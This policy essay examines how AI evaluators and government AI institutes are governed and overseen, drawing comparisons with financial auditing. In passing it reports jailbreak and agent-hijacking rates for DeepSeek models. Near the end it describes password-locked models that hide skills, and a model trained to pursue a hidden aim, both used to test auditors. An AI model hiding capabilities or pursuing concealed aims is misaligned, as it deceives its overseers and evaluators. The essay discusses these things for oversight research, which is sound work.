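Many of the problems that AI evaluators find would not qualify for the CVE list. Its rules define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems, or that breaks a security policy. A biased answer usually does neither. The rules also advise against assigning CVE numbers to methods of getting past "inherently imperfect" detection, which probably excludes many jailbreaks. Flaws in products that were never public should not get numbers either, so the list would mostly exclude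 flaws in unreleased models.

Other projects fill some of the gaps. The AI Incident Database assigns numbers to cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, drawn mostly from news reports. The AI Vulnerability Database catalogs failures of AI systems, including bias and security problems. In 2024, MITRE set up a way for companies to share anonymized reports of attacks on AI. The EvalEval Coalition's collection of published scores is perhaps the nearest thing to a registry of evaluation results. None of these appears to have become the standard reference that CVE is for software, and the reporting center that Longpre and colleagues proposed would still be useful.

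A registry of what models can do would be harder to build than a list of bugs.

| | Software flaw | Model capability |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one entry | Usually, a flaw that a programmer can fix separately from others | Unclear: "helps with hacking" could be one entry or hundreds |
| How outsiders confirm it | They try the attack on the same version | They repeat a test whose result depends on chance, prompts and tools |
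| What an empty record suggests | Nobody has reported a flaw | Nobody has brought out the ability, or nobody has tested for it |
| When the problem ends | When users install a fix | Often never, since the same skill may be useful and better tools may increase it |

A registry could avoid much of this difficulty by cataloging test results instead of capabilities. An entry for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol could list the exact model version, the tasks, the software around the model, the rule on cheating and all three time horizons. If OpenAI thought the rule was unfair, it could attach an objection but not remove the entry. If METR found a mistake, it could mark the entry as rejected and explain why. Anyone who rated the danger would do so separately and under their own name, so readers would not mistake the rating for a test result.

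Evaluators could write their own entries under common rules, as numbering authorities do. People who had no part in the original decision should hear appeals, and they should treat outsiders and members equally. Several organizations should keep full copies of the registry and have the right to continue it, so that it can survive losing its main funder.

The registry could start with results that are already public, even if developers don't want to take part. Curl's team became a numbering authority because strangers were already adding entries about its software. AI developers may join for the same reason.

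## Have government AI institutes earned trust?

The CVE list has relied on US government money, apparently without interference in its entries. Governments that test AI models have many more chances to influence what the public learns. So far, Britain's AISI has earned a fair amount of trust on specific technical questions. The American CAISI runs competent tests but publishes very little about American models. The European Union's AI Office has strong legal powers but hardly any public record of using them.

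### What a government can offer, and what it may want

A government can test for dangers that a private evaluator has no good way to judge. Countries keep nuclear weapon designs secret, for example, so only people with security clearances can write a serious test of whether a model would help someone build a bomb. Governments also have public money and no AI model to sell, and they can change the law if developers refuse to cooperate. They are also large customers, and CAISI has an agreement to support AI evaluation when federal agencies buy the technology, according to NIST, which houses it. A developer that ignores a nonprofit's report may take more notice of one that a government buyer will read before deciding on a contract.

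But ministers can tell an institute what to study. In February 2025, the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on freedom of speech. The government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. The department that runs AISI was therefore pursuing a partnership with a company whose models AISI tests. There is no sign that this softened a result, but skeptics look for ties of this kind.

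Promoting the American AI industry is part of the job of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the center as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing commercial AI, and as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in the technology. That mission gives the center an obvious reason to prefer bad news about Chinese models to bad news about American ones.

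Secrecy makes either bias harder to detect. A government may have a good reason to hide how a model did on a weapons test, but it could use the same reason to hide a careless test. NIST learned the risk of secrecy when it relied on the NSA's secret expertise and adopted a random number generator with a possible trapdoor. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute wants evaluators to state their purpose and methods clearly and withhold only sensitive details.

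### AISI and CAISSI compared

| | AISI (Britain) | CAISSI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Study serious risks from advanced AI and advise the government | Test AI for safety and security risks, compare American and foreign models, and work with industry |
| Annual budget | About £66 million | About $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Far smaller, with no permanent director since July 2026 |
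| Access to unreleased models | Developers agree to it | Developers agree to it |
| Published model evaluations | American and Chinese models | Apparently only Chinese models since June 2025 |
| Protection from politicians | Little, since it is part of a government department | Little, since the White House can remove its director |

The funding gap is striking because most leading developers are American. In six months of 2026, METR raised commitments worth about seven times CAISI's annual budget. With so little money, CAISI can evaluate only a few models for a few risks, and it may depend more on developers for help.

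Neither institute can make a company hand over an unreleased model. AISI has said that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a model's safety and that it does not aim to declare any model "safe". This is an honest description of what a few weeks of testing can establish. However, when a developer mentions AISI in a system card, readers may think the British government has approved the product.

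UK AISI's main advantage over CAISI is its publication record. It has published results on Claude Mythos Preview, an American model it could test only with Anthropic's cooperation, and in July 2026 it published results on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone who suspects AISI of favoring one country can compare how it treated the American and Chinese models.

This is harder to do with CAISI. Since the Commerce Department re-established it under a new name in June 2025, every model evaluation identifiable in NIST's list of the center's publications has concerned Chinese models. A partly innocent explanation is that many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, so CAISI needs no permission to test them, while it tests unreleased American models under agreements that may restrict what it can publish. But AISI faces the same difficulty and still published on Mythos.

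### CAISSI's difficult year

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became the center's director. The White House removed him four days later. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, people attributed the decision partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would take over as acting head. The center still had no permanent director in November.

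The center also became less open. In May, the Commerce Department removed part of a web page describing agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, officials told the center to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources.

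Politicians from both parties objected. On June 30, Republican senator Ted Budd called for publication to resume, arguing that it would help America stay ahead in AI (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). On August 4, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the White House to explain how it assessed frontier models (MLex, *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment*, 2026). *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2026) requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a secret annex if necessary.

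Nine days later, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Khanna (2026) asked why the center had lost two directors and why the government had blocked its reports. He also complained that the center no longer published results on whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party propaganda, although under President Trump's AI plan it was supposed to study this and publish "as appropriate". This counts against the view that CAISI exists to embarrass China, because the government seems to have held back results that would have served that purpose.

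Budd had sent his letter to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage the center. The administration now planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

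In November, the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center. Still, the two stories agree on the main point, that control of the center is moving toward people who work directly for the president.

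Critics in the AP story fear that officials will change or play down findings to suit the technology industry. An informal reporting line makes that harder to detect than a formal transfer would. If a law put the center under the White House, Congress could at least ask who had approved a report. When a civil servant gets a phone call from someone who isn't officially their boss, there may be no record of who decided what.

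Defenders of the arrangement argue that being close to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown why the center's leaders should be nearer to decisions about AI. As an argument about influence, this is reasonable, because a warning that reaches the president before a release could prevent more harm than an excellent report that no one in power reads. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, though it has an interest in who tests its models.

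But an institute can have influence without earning public trust. If CAISSI privately persuaded a developer to delay a dangerous model, it would have done its job, but skeptics would have no way to know. The promised money also hadn't arrived by November, when the AP still reported a budget of $10 million.

The center is still publishing, so news reports that it has stopped are also too strong. NIST's list includes assessments of three Chinese models released since the middle of June: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It also includes new guidance on handling incidents during AI training and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, which is open for public comment until February 22, 2027. CAISI is therefore still showing outsiders some of its methods and inviting criticism, but the public lacks its findings on the models that most Americans use.

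### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

CAISI's best-known publication is its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The center compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

NIST reported these main results:

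| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| Programming and hacking | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance |
| Hijacking | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents using frontier American models |
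| Jailbreaks | With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
| Propaganda | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives |

The government made it easy to accuse the center of national bias. Lutnick announced that the report showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A careful evaluator would not let a politician introduce its results that way. The choice of subject was also political, since Trump's AI plan had ordered the center to evaluate Chinese models.

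The choice of questions could also have tilted the results. The propaganda test counted only the Chinese government's talking points, so an American model that repeated Washington's would not have been penalized. The center could have added questions about American political narratives, written by people motivated to find them. The headline about cost was also broader than the evidence, because it was based on one cheaper American model, not all four. For hijacking, the press release gave a ratio without the underlying rates. A company choosing a model would want those rates, because 12 times as likely could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%.

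None of this shows that the measurements were wrong. Anyone can download the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, so outsiders can rerun the public benchmarks and try a common jailbreak. A result as lopsided as 94% against 8% would be easy to disprove if it were badly wrong. The full report also describes the benchmarks and how the center scored propaganda. For the private tests, though, readers must trust the center about both the questions and the answers.

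When the center tested another model for propaganda in December 2025, it expanded the set of questions, and NIST (2025) warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with DeepSeek's. The warning was good practice, but anyone who wanted to know whether Chinese models were becoming more or less censored would have needed the old questions too.

### What changed in the later tests

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) is more convincing. NIST says the center chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. The center also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a well-known science test, to make sure it was running the model properly. It reported that the new DeepSeek model was cheaper than the closest American rival on five of seven benchmarks, a finding that did not suit Lutnick's message.

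The main conclusion was that DeepSeek V4 lagged about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own chosen tests put it level with models only two months old. To combine its nine benchmarks into one score, the center borrowed a method from school exams, which treats each model as a student and each task as a question. The chance of a right answer depends on the student's ability θ and the question's difficulty δ:

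p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The center then put ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

That gap came mostly from three benchmarks. GPT-5.5 led by 39 percentage points on a set of hacking puzzles, 34 on a test of translating software into other programming languages, and 33 on abstract reasoning. On the other six benchmarks, it was never more than seven points ahead. The translation and abstract reasoning tests are not public, and the center estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a sample of the puzzles. The eight-month figure therefore relies heavily on evidence that outsiders can't fully check, although ARC Prize, which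 owns the abstract reasoning test, could confirm one part of it. The secret tests may well be the most accurate ones, because models can't have memorized them.

Working with another country is a good way to answer the charge of bias. In July, the center and the UK's AISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and published the results a week after the model's release. One test was a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

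The two institutes were open about the limits of their results. They called the results preliminary and noted that the simulated network had no defenders. They estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from only 41 tasks, so the margin of error was larger than for other models. They also explained that they had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full abilities. The American models were more capable in the test, but that doesn't make them the greater danger in practice, because the public cannot use them with those safeguards off, while anyone could soon download Kimi K3, whose safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks.

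Japan is the third government to examine a Chinese model that CAISSI assessed. On October 30, its institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3, which found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Japan and Britain are American allies, so their findings may not persuade a reader in Beijing. A replication by a country with no stake in the rivalry would be more persuasive, and CAISSI wouldn't have to arrange it, since anyone can download the model.

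### The EU can demand access

Unlike AISI and CAISI, the EU's AI Office can test models as part of enforcing the law. It belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The Office can test a model if the company's documents don't settle whether the company is following the rules. It can also investigate serious risks from the most capable models by testing them, for instance after an alert from the independent scientific panel set up under the Act.

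The Commission can request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including the source code. It can appoint outside experts who are independent of AI companies to do the testing. If a company refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn.

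The Office therefore has little reason to fear not being invited back. Companies can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, so if the Commission used a test to justify one, it would have to defend that test against well-paid lawyers with every reason to find its flaws, a level of scrutiny few evaluators face.

Even under the Act, the Commission could go easy on a European developer because it wants Europe to have successful AI companies, or use an investigation as leverage in trade negotiations with the United States. The Act's testing provisions don't require the Commission to publish its findings, and the Act protects companies' trade secrets, so a skeptic might see only a fine and a short press release and learn little about the test behind them.

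The Office also has less experience than you would expect given its powers. It took part in two of the international institutes' three joint exercises, and in the last one it ran hacking tests and analyzed the records, but Adan and colleagues found no evidence that it had designed any part of an exercise. Running a test that Britain designed is useful practice, but a company facing a fine will ask why the Office chose that test and what its score means.

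### Who controls the joint tests?

Adan and colleagues used the published reports on the three exercises to record what each of the ten members did. They distinguished authority over what to test and how to score it from control over the models and computers. An institute can have one without the other, but it needs both to repeat a test on its own.

| Role across the three exercises | Institutes | Exercises where they led or designed new parts |
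|---|---|---|
| Led at least part of every exercise and ran models each time | Britain and Singapore | All three |
| Led part of one exercise and ran models in it | Japan and the United States | One each |
| Never led, but ran models at least once | Australia, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office | Two each for Australia and France, one for South Korea, none for the EU AI Office |
| No record of running models | Kenya and Canada | One for Kenya, none for Canada |

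The United States helped lead the first exercise, had a small part in the second and did not join the third. Of the nine institutes in the third, six ran models and two set most of the rules. Many governments' names on a joint report therefore don't necessarily mean that each government checked the results.

Kenya, the only African member, gained more say over what was tested but not over how the tests were run. In the second exercise, its staff checked and analyzed models' answers in Kiswahili. In the third, they wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, risks that the other institutes might have treated differently or missed. Singapore then ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own method. Kenya's institute was one of four that made substantial design contributions without leading, and the only one of them with no record of running a model.

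This division of work may have reduced the quality of the results. In the third exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers between 15% and 41% of the time, depending on the scoring model, and the disagreement was generally worst for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice a bad Kiswahili score but had no control over the scorer. No Indian institute took part, so none could point out bad Telugu or Hindi scores. Adan and colleagues add that they can't tell from their records whether the division of control caused the errors.

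The records have other gaps. Reports may describe the leaders' work in more detail than everyone else's, so they could have left out roles that other institutes played. Documents also can't show whether an institute wanted to run models. Canada is rich and has no recorded model runs either, so poverty alone doesn't explain Kenya's position. Both countries may have agreed to specialize in languages.

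Independent testing does not always require a large budget. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects. In one of them, Sunbird AI in Uganda designed, ran and published its own study of speech recognition using about 20 hours on advanced chips. Tests of frontier agents cost much more, but a small institute should be able to afford to rerun Kenya's ten tasks. The paper recommends that each participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the exercise and have the right to publish separately. Kenya could then tell the public if it thought Singapore had scored its tasks wrongly.

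## Who should appoint, approve and discipline evaluators?

Government institutes answer to ministers, but private evaluators mostly answer to their clients and donors. This will soon matter more in the United States, where six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, but nobody has decided who may audit them.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The accord is two pages long. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

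1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this and receives the auditors' reports.

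The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's authors as writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

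The companies agreed on dates in December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. According to Stan, the task force's chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020, so he has supervised the body that inspects America's financial auditors.

The new commitments changed the auditor's job slightly. Under the accord, the auditor assesses a company's controls, and an accountant could do much of that without running a model. Under the White House statement, which Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which seems to require technical tests.

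The deadlines are also in an odd order. The companies have until January 31 to put minimum standards for their controls in place, a month after they are due to hire the auditors who will judge those controls. They also "will aim" to have their independent board committees meet by the same date. Managers may therefore choose the auditor before the committee that is supposed to oversee it has met.

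Desai argued that because the accord does not define qualifications or independence, two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. One might even hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Desai and Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, the auditor who wrote in Federal News Network, both work for firms that sell audits.

Their complaint is still correct, but a skeptic should be more careful with the remedies they propose, since a firm that already has accreditation will naturally think accreditation is important. Some critics who don't sell audits doubt that better auditors would be enough. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that the only way to reduce the risks is legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

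### Five ways to oversee an evaluator

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who inspects its work | What can happen after a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional self-regulation, as with SOC 2 | The developer | Other members of the profession | The professional body can demand corrections or expel the evaluator |
| Accreditation, as with testing laboratories | The developer | An accreditation body, which the evaluator usually pays | The evaluator can lose its accreditation |
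| A statutory overseer, as with US financial audits | The developer's board | A public body with legal powers | The overseer can fine the evaluator or ban it from the work |
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer, from a list of license holders | The government office that grants the licenses | The verifier can lose its license |
| Direct government examination, as with banks | The government, which sends its own staff | The agency's managers and the legislature | Legislators can hold hearings or change the agency |

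Self-regulation is the quickest to set up, and the reviewers understand the work. But reviewers may go easy on a firm that could review them next.

An accreditation body checks whether an organization is competent and impartial enough for a particular kind of work. The international standard for laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, includes requirements for staff skills, equipment and the uncertainty of results. Assessors visit the laboratory and watch its staff work. They may also review how its results compared with those of other laboratories that tested the same sample. Accreditation would suit routine AI tests with agreed methods, but it would work less well for a new kind of test, because nobody yet knows what competent work looks like.

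Accreditation also can't help if the evaluator looks at the wrong thing. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, an officially approved inspection body, certified its quality system. The inspectors announced their visits and concentrated on paperwork, and PIP hid the silicone before they arrived. An AI auditor who told a developer in advance which logs it would read could be fooled in the same way.

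The idea of licensed private verifiers comes from "regulatory markets", a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government sets the goal, such as an acceptable level of risk. Private verifiers compete to find the best way of checking that companies meet it, and each company must choose a verifier. The government checks the verifiers' results instead of writing every technical rule. This could keep up with AI better than legislation does, but it only works if the government can tell when a verifier is doing badly. To judge that well, an agency needs many of the experts that the scheme was meant to let it avoid hiring.

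Under direct examination, a company doesn't choose its evaluator. Large American banks have government examiners who work with them all year, and a bank can't replace one who is too strict. But the examiners' findings are mostly secret, and the examiners don't always act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, who had seen many of the problems but hadn't made the bank fix them.

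### Financial auditing after Enron

American accountants regulated themselves until 2002. Large audit firms reviewed one another every three years, and in more than two decades no big firm had failed a review. Arthur Andersen received a clean review from Deloitte about a month after its client Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work.

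Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed who hires, pays and disciplines the auditors of listed companies:

- A committee of independent directors, not the managers, hires the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work.
- The auditor may not sell the same client certain other services, such as designing its financial systems.
- The lead partner has to leave the account after five years.
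- A firm must wait a year before auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief came from its audit team.
- A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects audits and punishes bad work.

The law still lets companies choose and pay their auditors, whereas auditors in Gujarat were assigned at random. A compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers funds the PCAOB itself, and none of them can reduce its share of the levy by complaining about an inspection.

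The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors pick some audits because they look risky and others at random. They read the auditors' working papers, focus on the hardest parts and question the staff. The firm can reply before the board publishes a report. The most serious findings concern audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence.

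Inspectors found at least one such failure in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four biggest American audit firms, the rates were 26% and 20%. An auditor can fail to check a number that happens to be right, and the sample deliberately includes many risky audits, so these rates don't measure how many companies published false accounts. AI auditors will probably do worse than this at first, because financial auditors have had more than a century to develop their methods and work under a regulator that can ban them.

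There is some evidence that inspections make auditors more careful. A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections and others in countries that blocked them. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. The countries differed in other ways too, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment would provide.

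The board has weaknesses that an overseer of AI evaluators should try to avoid. It doesn't name the companies whose audits were poor, so investors can't tell whether to worry about their own shares. It also keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's general quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a good reason to improve, but a client choosing an auditor that year won't know about them.

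Inspectors can also leak their plans to the firms they inspect. In 2015, KPMG hired an employee of the board who brought confidential plans showing which KPMG audits the board would inspect. KPMG staff later used such information to revise working papers before inspectors saw them. In 2019, the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on training exams. An AI overseer would have the same problem if its staff hoped to work for evaluators, because the list of upcoming checks would be valuable to those evaluators.

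The PCAOB's independence from politics is limited too. A levy spares it an annual fight over money but doesn't protect its leaders. The SEC appoints the board's members, and after a 2010 Supreme Court ruling it can remove them without proving misconduct. In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and move its work to the SEC, but the Senate's rules for budget bills blocked the plan. The SEC's chairman then asked the board's chair, Erica Williams, to resign, and she did. The SEC appointed a new board chairman early in 2026.

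### Rules in force and proposed

No AI law yet gives evaluators an overseer like the PCAOB. Existing rules mostly require developers to use outside evaluators or to disclose whether they did.

| Rule | Status | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | In use since 2025, voluntary | Developers that sign it use qualified, independent external evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions |
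| California's SB 53 | Law | Large developers publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Law | Large developers hire a third party each year to audit their compliance |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law | An office in the state's financial regulator oversees large developers |
| California's SB 813 | Did not pass in 2025 | The state would approve private verifiers, and developers they certified would get some protection in lawsuits |
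| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in Congress | A federal regulator, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed in Congress | A federal regulator would have to approve advanced models before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies |

The EU code is the most specific about qualifications. It says external evaluators should know the risk they are testing for, have experience testing models and be able to protect confidential information. The developer still chooses them. The developer also doesn't have to use external evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, found nobody qualified.

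That last exception is reasonable in a field with few experts, but a developer could abuse it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. The AI Office could prevent this by asking to see the rejected offers. It should also ask the evaluators why they said no.

SB 813 would have given certified developers legal protection, which they might have preferred to a duty to get certified. But legal protection makes a lenient verifier more valuable, because a developer that expected lawsuits would want the easiest certificate that a court would accept. Verifiers should therefore share some of the liability when they approve a system after a careless evaluation.

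All three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The proposals would rely more on direct examination than the accord does. Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would resemble bank examiners. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank is a reason to require them to publish at least a summary of the warnings a company has not dealt with.

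An older proposal is closer to the PCAOB. In 2021, the computer scientist Deborah Raji suggested a national incident reporting system to help decide what to audit first, and an independent board to certify auditors, set standards and oversee their work. Certified auditors would also get access to companies' data through a regulator, according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*. This would fix a serious gap in the accord, which gives auditors no power to demand access. *Outsider Oversight* warns that companies can ignore an audit, or co-opt even a good one, as happened with AI hiring tools. The board would therefore need to follow up on what developers did with the findings.

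### One body or several?

If one public body evaluated every frontier model, developers couldn't shop for a lenient evaluator and readers could compare all the results. But a single mistake would affect every model, and politicians would only have to pressure one organization. CAISSI lost two directors in a few months, and for a time officials told it to stop publishing. A country that relied on it alone would have had no other evaluations to consult.

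Several competing evaluators would bring different methods and opinions, but developers could exploit the differences. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability and each of three evaluators independently has an 80% chance of noticing it. If the developer hires only one, that evaluator will miss the danger 20% of the time. If the developer hires all three privately and publishes only the most reassuring report, the chance that at least one evaluator missed the danger rises to about 49% (1 − 0.8³). If the developer had to publish every report, the public would not learn of the danger only when all three evaluators missed it, which would happen less than 1% of the time.

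Letting manufacturers shop for an evaluator has caused trouble in medicine. A manufacturer could take a new device to any of dozens of approved private bodies, and a certificate from one was valid throughout the EU. In 2012, journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with the same faults as one already recalled, and found a body willing to let it onto the market.

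American financial rules make it easier to see when a company shops for a lenient auditor. A listed company that changes its auditor has to announce it within four business days and report any recent disagreements with the old one. The old auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. The six companies in the accord could immediately adopt the same rule for their evaluators, and it would be little burden unless they had something to hide.

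Strict approval rules reduce shopping for lenient evaluators but also keep some evaluators out. After Sarbanes-Oxley, more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that the firms that left tended to be worse than those that stayed, so their clients probably got better audits afterward. The same may not happen in AI, where a five-person university group might be the best in the world at testing biological risks but have no compliance department. An overseer could give such a group a license limited to one subject and help pay for its security.

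Europe's experience with medical devices also shows that rules can get stricter faster than people can be trained. New EU rules required the bodies that check devices to requalify and to do more thorough checks. Soon there were too few of these bodies to handle the work, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines by several years to keep useful devices on the market. If every large AI developer needs an annual audit from the same few specialists, governments will face pressure to delay the audits or accept weaker ones. Desai points out that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Joint teams would leave the scarce specialists free to test models.

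A small field is also difficult to discipline. Andersen collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice in 2002, leaving only four big audit firms. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm never recovered. When prosecutors caught KPMG selling illegal tax shelters, they settled with it in 2005 instead of putting it on trial, partly because they feared losing another big firm. Suspending METR or Apollo Research might leave some AI models without a competent tester, so an AI overseer should have milder penalties, such as a fine, a ban for the person responsible or a second team to check all the evaluator's work for a year.

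The best arrangement is probably several evaluators under one statutory overseer. The overseer would license the evaluators, assign them to developers, inspect a sample of their work and publish the results. A levy would fund the overseer, and its leaders would serve fixed terms that politicians could end early only for misconduct, as far as the constitution allows. Government institutes could still test models, particularly for weapons risks. Until a law creates the overseer, a developer's independent directors should at least hire its evaluator, as they do the auditor of a company's accounts.

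### Scoring evaluators on their record

A license shows only that an evaluator once met some requirements. An overseer could plant faults to test more directly whether the evaluator finds problems. For example, it could train a model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a certain password, then ask evaluators who don't know about the password what the model can do.

In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data, so an overseer should compare only evaluators who had similar access.

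Small tests can give the wrong answer. Suppose a good evaluator finds 90% of planted faults, a weak one finds 60%, and the pass mark is 80%. With 10 faults, the good evaluator passes 93% of the time and the weak one 17%. With 20 faults, the figures are 96% and 5%. The overseer also needs to include models with no planted fault. Otherwise an evaluator could get a perfect score by declaring every model dangerous.

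Planted faults are most useful when the evaluator doesn't know it is being tested, but this is hard to arrange with frontier models because evaluators know which developer they are visiting. The overseer could ask a developer to slip a doctored model or a false log entry into a routine evaluation, with a rule that someone must reveal the fault before the report comes out. The overseer would then have to make sure the developer didn't warn a friendly evaluator.

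Repeat tests by a second team, like the backchecks in Gujarat, measure how reliable an evaluator's results are. If both teams' results are equally precise and unbiased, the second result should fall within the first team's 95% range only about 83% of the time, because the second result has its own random error. An evaluator whose ranges contained the second result only half the time would be overstating its precision or making mistakes. An evaluator that reported very wide ranges would pass easily, so the score should also reward narrow ranges.

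Later events can show whether an evaluator's judgment was good. Before a release, each evaluator could give the probability of specific events, such as someone publishing a way around the model's safeguards within 90 days. One simple measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast would score 0.09 if the event occurred and 0.49 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and averaging them over many forecasts rewards evaluators for reporting the probabilities they believe.

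Scoring evaluators on how well they predict incidents works for common problems but not for catastrophes, which are too rare to provide a useful record. A good warning can also prevent the event it predicted and so look like a false alarm. Evaluators could reduce this problem by forecasting what will happen if the developer changes nothing. If the developer then fixed the fault, the overseer would not score that forecast. Incident reports also have to be reliable, or evaluators would get better scores when developers hid accidents.

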